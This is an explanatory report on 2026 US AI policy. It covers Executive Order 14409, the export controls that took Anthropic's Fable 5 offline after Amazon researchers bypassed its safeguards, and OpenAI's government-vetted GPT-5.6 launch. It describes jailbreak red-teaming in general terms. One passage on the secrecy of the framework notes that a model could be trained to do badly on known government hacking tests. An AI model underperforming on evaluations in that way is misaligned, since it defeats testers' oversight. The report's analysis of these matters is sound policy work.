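On Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the ceremony. Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, Trump spoke with Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). The White House then cancelled the ceremony when some executives were already in the air. Bessent and Wiles were surprised and unhappy, and Wiles told colleagues that Sacks had changed the president's mind in a last-minute call (Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*).

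Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. He said the United States was leading China in AI and he did not want to get in the way of that lead. "I really thought it could've been a blocker," he added, according to The Hill. Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites some sources who said the signing was postponed because several chief executives could not come. Both explanations may be true, but Trump's fits better with the version he later signed, which shortened the window.

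The 90-day window may have been too long. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every model qualified and every developer used the full 90 days, government testers would have about six models to test at any time, compared with about two under a 30-day window. A long window also loses the developer sales and puts companies that volunteer at a disadvantage to those that don't. It also raised a diplomatic question, because a company that gave the US government access first might have to withhold the model from allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

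In *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), the law professors Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that these drawbacks were real but thought them worth accepting. They called the draft about as modest an intervention as the government could put in writing. Without it, they argued, officials would still seek access to new models, but privately and on terms that changed from case to case. Like Leicht and Phillips-Robins, they expected an unprepared White House to overreach after a scare. They published this on 26 May, seventeen days before the export controls on Fable 5.

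Events did not clearly vindicate them, however. Trump had signed a version of the order by 12 June, and the Commerce Department still turned to export controls. But the order's process did not exist yet, because agencies had until August to design it. What happened in June therefore doesn't show whether a working process would have restrained anyone.

### From the draft to the signed order

Trump discussed the order with Sacks and White House staff on Monday 1 June and signed it the next day. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) described the cancelled version as stricter. The article credited Sacks with several concessions: the shorter window, the voluntary framework and, with Hassett's deputy Ryan Baasch, the language against mandatory licensing.

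The draft published in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* was already voluntary and contained the same sentence disclaiming a licence as the signed order. Sacks and Baasch may have won those points in an earlier round of drafting, but not between 21 May and 2 June. The only substantive change in those twelve days was from 90 days to 30. The signed order also names the Secretary of Commerce as an official to consult, while the draft named only the director of NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) likewise concluded that the core of the draft had survived, including classified government review of frontier models.

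### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Most of the order concerns the government's own defences, and only Section 3 deals with the release of models. The table lists the operative clauses, with deadlines counted from 2 June, and shows which of the five abilities each clause relates to.

| Clause | What it provides | Deadline | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a), 2(b) | Priority for cyber defence of national security and military systems | 2 July | None directly |
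| 2(c) | CISA directives for civilian networks; easier access to defensive tools for states, hospitals, banks and utilities | 2 July | None directly |
| 2(d) | Clearinghouse for software flaws, led by the Treasury | 2 July | Acting, by repairing software |
| 2(e), 2(f) | Search for grant money; more hiring of cyber specialists | 2 July; 1 August | Testing, indirectly |
| 3(a) | Classified benchmarking and a threshold for "covered frontier models" | 1 August | Testing; deciding who may act, in part |
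| 3(b)(i), (ii) | Voluntary approach to the government, with access for up to 30 days | 1 August | Learning; testing |
| 3(b)(iii) | Joint selection of trusted partners | 1 August | Acting, by agreement only |
| 3(c) | No authority for a mandatory licence | None | Acting: no new power |
| 4 | Priority for prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | None | Acting against users of models |
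| 5 | Existing powers unaffected; no enforceable rights | None | Review: none supplied |

The clearinghouse in Section 2(d) responds most directly to what Mythos had done. When one model finds thousands of flaws and many organisations scan the same widely used software, its maintainers can receive more reports than they can handle, many of them duplicates. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to repair first and distribute the patches. Companies take part voluntarily. It does not restrict AI developers, and it would be useful whichever model found the flaws, including an open-weight one.

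The choice of the Treasury to run it puzzled people in the industry. CISA and NIST usually lead this kind of work, and one source who spoke to Axios questioned what expertise the Treasury had. Frazier and Rozenshtein suspected that the Treasury was chosen because of Bessent's influence over AI policy since April. That explanation is plausible, but influence is a weak reason to choose the Treasury, which would have to build or borrow skills that CISA already had, even in its reduced state.

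Section 3(a) of the order gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack and defend computers. They must also set the threshold for covered frontier models. The Congressional Research Service gives the deadline as 1 August. The process measures only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order.

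The director of the NSA makes the final decision. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stressed that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA is clearly qualified because finding and exploiting flaws is part of its work, and it can judge a model against methods that outsiders never see. But it also has a use for such models itself, and it works in secret. The order does not name CAISI, which had been testing models for two years.

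The wording leaves some doubt about what the NSA director decides. In the text on the White House site, "such a determination" follows a phrase about setting the threshold, which suggests one general decision, revised from time to time. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) treats it as a ruling on each model. Section 3(b) does provide for rulings on individual models, but it specifies only that developers may engage "the Federal Government" to obtain one, without naming an office to contact.

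The order also directs the government's personnel office to expand cyber hiring through the US Tech Force, a recruitment programme launched in December 2025. The programme had brought in ten employees by the day the order was signed, according to Washington Technology.

In both the draft and the signed order, Section 3(b)(ii) sets an access window of up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". That release comes before the public one, although news reports often described the window as a period before public release. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the public may therefore wait longer than 30 days. A developer that used the full window and then gave defenders a three-week lead would release the model to the public about seven weeks after first handing it over.

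Many of Anthropic's partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April. If the order had existed then, a full 30-day window for the government before partners got access would have had to open in roughly February, about when officials are said to have first heard of the model. If Anthropic had offered the government access later than that, it would have had to shorten the window or delay its partners' access. The order allows a window as short as an afternoon, because it sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum.

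The clause protects developers in some respects by subjecting the government's access to requirements on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, including precautions against insiders who might steal a model. But Section 3 does not specify who tells the company if testers find something alarming, what the company should then do, or whether the 30 days can be extended. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

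Section 3(b)(iii) of the order lets developers work with the government to choose which trusted partners get a covered model early. The White House had tried to influence that choice informally in April. The order makes its involvement a stated part of federal policy, but still requires the developer's agreement. The aim is to strengthen critical infrastructure, and officials may well know of a vulnerable water company that Anthropic does not. Frazier and Rozenshtein also warned that officials who help choose partners can favour some companies over others, and that a secret benchmark makes favouritism harder to detect. The order sets no selection criteria and gives excluded companies no way to object.

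Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Frazier and Rozenshtein read the identical wording in the draft as explicitly barring the order from becoming a licensing regime. That describes the order fairly, but the sentence applies only to Section 3 and does not forbid officials to restrict a model under another law.

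Section 5 of the order preserves whatever authority existing statutes give to any department, so the Commerce Department had the same power to impose export controls on 2 June as on 1 June. The section also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A developer could not sue under the order if officials kept its model past the thirtieth day or passed it to an agency that had no reason to have it. No clause requires the government to give reasons, publish the voluntary framework or hear an appeal, so of the five abilities, the order did least to supply the ability to explain, review and undo a decision.

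## How was Fable 5 taken offline, and on what legal authority?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter that required an export licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The letter relied on older export laws, which Executive Order 14409 had left intact ten days earlier. No court ruled on whether those laws cover a model that people use over the internet. The legal arguments published since suggest that they probably do not cover ordinary users' access.

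### From launch to shutdown

In April, the administration objected to Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos, but it later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company, which officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off the company's access when the government asked. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House had threatened export controls over the matter, although a source close to Anthropic said it acted without any such threat. The National Security Agency was already pressing for controls before Fable 5 came out.

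Fable 5 launched on Tuesday 9 June. Its safeguards pass many questions on subjects such as hacking and biology to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic had asked the US government, UK AISI and private testers to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic reported that after thousands of hours of testing, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks.

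The government also previewed the model before release, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had approved the launch (The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). If so, the approval gave Anthropic little protection, because no law or published procedure made it binding on the rest of the government.

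Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was also testing Fable 5. Its researchers found a way past some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else. Officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber skills of all frontier models, including those from other developers. The warning may have been less accidental than this account suggests. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to a Politico source, the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

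On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites an Anthropic source as saying that the government phoned at 1 pm Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". The caller gave no details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and users lost access at about 10 pm.

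According to the source's timeline, the 90-minute deadline applied to a demand that officials had made by phone, and it expired at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the letter arrived. Later accounts often describe the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the letter. The letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic needed a little over four and a half hours to carry it out.

### Eighteen days or nineteen

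Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend and met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Anthropic co-founder and chief compute officer Tom Brown later met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, while chief executive Dario Amodei kept a hands-off role. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that people familiar with the talks thought this reduced friction.

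On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. He dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

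The letter did not mention Fable 5, so for a few days the government allowed the version with fewer safeguards and kept the heavily protected one off the market. Officials doubted the safeguards, so they preferred to rely on knowing who the users were.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. The export controls lasted 18 days from the first letter to the last, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The Atlantic Council, a think tank, counts 19 days because it measures to the return of public access. The approved users of Mythos 5 waited 14 days for permission to use it again.

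### How a private letter can require an export licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the Commerce Department's main authority over exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS can require a company to get a licence before exporting a controlled item, and can refuse to grant one.

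Lutnick's letter of 12 June cited two provisions. The first, a section of the act, allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. The second, section 744.22 of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick wrote that he feared this would happen to Anthropic's models.

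Commerce normally publishes new export rules in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. But the regulations also let BIS privately notify a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The letter binds the company at once, without public notice or a comment period, and the company may be the only source of news about it. In April 2025, for example, BIS sent the chipmaker Nvidia a letter requiring a licence to sell its H20 chips to China. The only public record was Nvidia's securities filing, according to the National Law Review, and the company took a charge of $5.5 billion. The government published no document when it reversed the decision that July.

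The letter to Anthropic was therefore a familiar instrument with a much wider reach than usual. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has mostly used such letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China. Anthropic's letter covered every foreign national in the world. BIS also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter to change or withdraw it. In theory Anthropic could have applied for licences in the meantime, but this was impractical with hundreds of millions of users.

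### Why a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

Because people can carry knowledge of a technology abroad, the export regulations include a rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats that as an export to the person's home country. For example, if a German engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office works directly with a controlled model's weights, Anthropic has exported technology to Germany under this rule, even if the weights never leave the United States.

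Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so some early reports that only US citizens could use the models were slightly wrong. The order still covered students, visitors and workers on temporary visas, as well as everyone abroad.

Anthropic had never needed to know its users' nationalities. Checking where users connected from would have identified people abroad, but not foreign nationals in the United States. Many business customers had also built Fable 5 into their own software, so a request from an American company's account might have started with a foreign employee or contractor, or with an automated tool working for one. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace all such connections, including indirect ones.

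Switching the models off was the safest way to obey, because each mistake could bring criminal penalties. Reddie suggests that a complete shutdown might also have served a political purpose for Anthropic, presumably by showing the public how much harm the order did. That is possible, but the letter of 26 June supports the company's explanation, because Lutnick had to explicitly exempt foreign employees even for a short list of vetted American organisations.

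### What did the evidence show?

The government published no account of its evidence. In making the government's case to reporters, officials said that Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and obtained information that could help with a cyberattack. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". An official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's level.

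Anthropic replied that the technique had produced nothing special. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same software flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model that Anthropic tried could do this too, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The Kimi result is especially awkward for the government because its letter cited concern about foreign military intelligence, and China's military had little need of Fable 5 for something a Chinese model could already do.

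On 14 June, more than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. The Atlantic Council later put the number at over one hundred. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a security researcher who had seen the Amazon work disputed that it was a jailbreak and described it as defensive research.

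Hoefer also explains why the two sides kept failing to address each other's arguments. Anthropic argued about how much the model added to what an attacker could already get elsewhere, while the government seems to have asked whether it had a dangerous ability at all. In the government's view, Fable 5 contained the full hacking skill of Mythos 5 behind a barrier. Amazon had just shown that the barrier had a gap, and that mattered more to the government than what had come through it so far.

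That worry is reasonable in principle, but Anthropic had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a margin of safety. A small breach would then let through only requests from this margin, not dangerous ones. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique unlocked only requests within the margin. The company also kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and study attempts to get past the filters.

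The best evidence for Anthropic's view comes from CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. CAISI tested both the launch safeguards and Anthropic's improved version, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own specialists thought highly of the same safeguards whose weakness had led it to act. But Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, was incomplete. It mentioned only that the technique had identified some minor, previously known flaws. The company disclosed the exploit code on 30 June.

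Officials may also have had reasons they kept secret. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Such a group could use the model to attack American systems or train a copy on its answers. The source did not explain how the group had gained access or how the White House had found out. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials never raised the subject when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

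### The officials' account

Officials blamed Anthropic's attitude at least as much as its model. One senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort" and said colleagues had first spent hours pleading with the company to cooperate, according to a Politico report cited by the Atlantic Council. In Sacks's account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly after he refused. Bessent told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, published by the privacy association IAPP, summarizes Politico's reporting that officials were unmoved by Amodei's arguments because they felt Amazon had given them "proof". Another official accused the company of "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export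 controls on latest AI models*).

Sources close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix the problem. Both sides agree that Anthropic thought the finding was minor and kept Fable 5 running until the letter came, but they disagree on whether it was willing to repair the safeguards while the model stayed online. Anthropic did not announce the improved filter that settled the matter until 30 June, so withdrawing the model was probably the only demand it could have met within 90 minutes. In the days after the shutdown, officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which security experts regard as impossible for any current model.

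Officials also complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June. This is hard to accept because the order's review was voluntary. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) also points out that the controls came before the order's testing process could have existed.

In October, Semafor reported a claim from the officials' side that Anthropic had refused access. If this refers to government testing before the launch, it conflicts with the accounts from June. HSF Kramer describes a preview for the government and cooperation to reduce the risks, and Anthropic listed the US government first among those that had tested Fable 5's safeguards.

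### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Many people suspected that the order was a punishment, because the government was already fighting Anthropic in court. The dispute began over a contract worth up to $200 million that Anthropic won from the Pentagon in July 2025, when three other AI companies won similar contracts. Anthropic's models were already running on classified networks. Talks on new terms broke down because Anthropic wanted to rule out the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons, and that such surveillance violated Americans' basic rights.

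On 27 February 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation that followed in March. The designation is meant for suppliers that might let an enemy tamper with military systems. The Pentagon had never applied it to an American company before, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. By May, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight other technology companies on its classified systems.

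Anthropic sued, with mixed results. A federal judge suspended parts of the government's action on 26 March, and the Brennan Center reports that a judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) reports that by October one court had permanently blocked a key designation on constitutional and procedural grounds, but an appeals court had upheld another, which still lets the Pentagon remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

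Some of what happened in June fits the theory that the export controls continued this fight. The government singled out one company. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order and wrote that each day proved he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Officials told Axios that the company had "screwed" those who wanted to give it another chance, and they were annoyed that it had brought in a security expert they saw as a "radical Democrat".

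Other facts suggest that revenge was not the motive. The Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, sent the letter, and the White House had spent the spring repairing relations with Anthropic. The complaint came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, and Lutnick lifted the controls within three weeks. The administration also asked OpenAI, with which it had no such dispute, to limit a launch that month. Sacks and a White House official denied any link to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

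Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, wrote that he could not tell whether he was seeing "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". The public evidence does not settle the question, but it suggests that officials already distrusted the company, partly because of the Mythos partner list, and so were less willing to believe Amodei when he said the problem was small. A published procedure would have made his credibility less important, because the decision would have depended on test results.

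### What Anthropic agreed to

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and to report malicious activity. A careful developer would largely do the first and third anyway. The second matters more because it gives the government a role in models that did not yet exist.

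Anthropic said in its own announcement that its new filter blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to let officials test the safeguards as well as the models. It also promised to set aside staff and computing capacity for joint research, and to share its threat reports with the government before publishing them.

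It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate a technique on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first measure. Officials and Anthropic had no such shared scale on 12 June, which is partly why officials could see the technique as a weapon while Anthropic saw it as routine defensive work.

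The letter lifting the controls also reserves the department's right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane, whose lawyers represented a customer that sued over the order, emphasises that the letter sets no criteria for restoring the controls and offers no hearing or appeal, and that the exact terms of the commitments remain secret. The firm has an interest in criticising the department, but these gaps are real. Almost any new discovery could satisfy the condition "should circumstances change".

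### Would the order have survived in court?

Legion LegalTech, an American startup that had built its litigation software on Fable 5, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June (The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026)). It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). It mainly argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)).

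The central question is whether someone who types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer has received an export. The answer depends on who gets what:

| Who gets access | The government's best argument | The main obstacle | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign staff at Anthropic who handle the weights | The weights are the technology itself | The order covers all nationalities, not just those of listed countries | The order's strongest part |
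| Foreign users in the United States | Using the model reveals its technology | Users see answers, never weights or source code | Probably unlawful |
| Users abroad | Remote access amounts to sending the model abroad | The weights stay on Anthropic's servers | Probably unlawful |

The government's legal case is easiest to make for staff who work with the weights. Both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay treat weights as "technology" under the regulations. But a control limited to weights would not have applied to ordinary users. Rozenshtein points out that it might also have kept foreign researchers at Anthropic from helping to fix the safeguards.

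For users inside the United States, the government needed to show a "release" of technology. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that finding a release here is a considerable stretch. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed export rule, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

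This comparison weakens the government's most promising reply, which is that a chatbot's answers count as a release because they make distillation possible. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But if the chance of laborious reconstruction does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

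Users abroad raise a similar difficulty. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives, evidently seeing a gap in existing law, passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the controls to remote access.

Rozenshtein suggests a way round the problem. The regulations control some tools for cyberattacks, and they define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. An answer from Fable 5 that explained how to build such a tool might therefore itself be an export. But the letter required a licence for the models and did not mention their answers. Because most answers concern things like spreadsheets and homework, this theory would support a ban on certain outputs much better than a ban on all foreign users.

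The letter's reliance on section 744.22 is another weakness. That rule concerns military intelligence services in a short list of countries, but the order also applied to ordinary users elsewhere, such as a nurse in Norway. The government could argue that Anthropic could not tell such users from Chinese officers, but the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic could also have invoked an exemption for widely disseminated software, though it might not have covered Fable 5, which was widely available only as a service.

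Commerce did have a rule written for AI models, the Diffusion Rule, which limited the export of model weights. Both the Harvard Law Review essay and Rozenshtein describe it as rescinded, but the National Law Review shows that Commerce only announced it would stop enforcing the rule, and that the text remained in the regulations. Reviving it would have been awkward for an administration that had denounced it. The rule also controls only weights, so it would not have affected ordinary users. The government's sanctions powers are broader, since the Treasury has used them to restrict cloud services for Russia. But the statute behind them protects "informational materials", and the Harvard Law Review essay describes them as an even weaker legal basis.

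The government would have had advantages in court too. Judges are often reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging arbitrary government action, so a challenger has to make the harder argument that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Commerce could have added that the order never barred Legion, an American company, from using anything, and that Anthropic had chosen to switch the model off for Americans.

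Experts disagreed somewhat about how strong the order's legal basis was. On 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible. A few days later, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because of free speech concerns. The Harvard Law Review essay describes the order's basis as novel and uncertain.

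A court that ruled on the merits would probably have upheld the order for staff who handle the weights and struck it down for almost everyone else. But that ruling might have taken months, and the controls lasted only 18 days. Legion dropped its case once Fable 5 was available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The Commerce Department can therefore send another company the same kind of letter without contradicting any ruling.

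## Is the voluntary US review voluntary in practice?

No US law requires developers to show the government a new AI model before launch, and the White House says they don't need its permission to release one. In the summer of 2026, however, OpenAI let officials vet the first customers for GPT-5.6 and waited for their approval before releasing the model to everyone. Companies can decline the review set up by Executive Order 14409, but after the Fable 5 shutdown, none of the leading developers could be sure what the consequences of declining would be.

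### The launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had meetings at the White House in early June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that the company knew it might have to stagger the release. On 24 June, Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

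By Thursday, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to offer the model only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. In April, officials had only opposed wider access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already chosen to limit.

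A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's results partly support that description. OpenAI reported that Sol, the most powerful of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, while producing only about a third as much output. However, in OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not combine them into a complete attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below the "critical" level on its own scale of cyber risk. It had also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time for automated attempts to break Sol's safeguards.

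The government's threshold was hard to infer from its behaviour. On Monday of the same week, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model that rivals Mythos. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) noted that the update met little political resistance. OpenAI aimed that model at security companies and researchers, so officials may have cared more about who would get GPT-5.6 than about what it could do. That distinction would be sensible, but it was not in any public rule.

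The preview began on Friday 26 June with about 20 companies. Roytburg and Nolan reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) that OpenAI sent officials the names of proposed customers and the government gave feedback. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Axios reported that officials had to approve each customer, a stricter process than OpenAI had expected.

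Altman called the limited launch "bad news" on social media. He had already told employees that it was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI said it went along because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks. According to the company, officials supported that plan as long as further testing raised no concerns, so the public launch depended partly on what the government found.

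CAISI did the additional testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer CAISI's questions. On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and Axios published the report the next day. A White House official objected to the phrase, said decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", and pointed to the order's ban on mandatory licensing. But OpenAI also said it had received a green light from the government's leadership, according to Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (2026).

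GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said that day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but he did not say what the changes were. If they were stronger safeguards, the talks may have done some good. Altman also sounded more relaxed than in June, saying that government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick" and that he expected the next one to go more smoothly.

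### A framework that stays private

On 3 August an official said that agencies had met the June order's deadline for designing the review. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August White House staff went through the final design with invited companies. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended, as Forlini reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

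Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people whom officials briefed at those meetings. They told Axios that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", but does not clearly define either term. This seems wider than the order's test, which covers only cyber skills. But the framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it should restrict them once they are released. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported the next day that officials might change this.

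The people briefed also said that during its 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, let few employees use it, and keep detailed logs of who did. These rules should reassure a developer that fears theft of its model. Various officials would take part, so no single office would run the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they plan to sell. Testers then learn more about what the public will get, since late training and new safeguards can change a model's behaviour a good deal. But a problem found this late is more likely to delay the launch, and a developer with a set date has less time to fix it.

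The White House did not plan to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found that nobody outside the process, including American allies, knew whether a foreign government could count as a trusted partner. Officials nevertheless told the companies that they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework, according to Semafor.

Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and the likelihood that the document would change as the technology developed. National security is a good reason to hide the tests, because a developer that knew exactly which hacking tasks the National Security Agency used could train a model to do badly on them. It is a weaker reason to hide who may submit a model, how long a review lasts or what happens when officials disagree with the company. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told The Daily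 Signal that the government might need to classify its benchmark, but he saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

The argument that the document is still changing is even weaker, since governments often revise published rules. An official explained more bluntly on 3 August that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

People who otherwise disagree about regulating AI criticized the administration's approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants tougher rules, described the framework as the rulebook for keeping companies from endangering the public and said it could not work if only the companies knew what was in it (Fortune, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually wants lighter rules, told Semafor that the administration was creating something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than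 Biden's policy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling".

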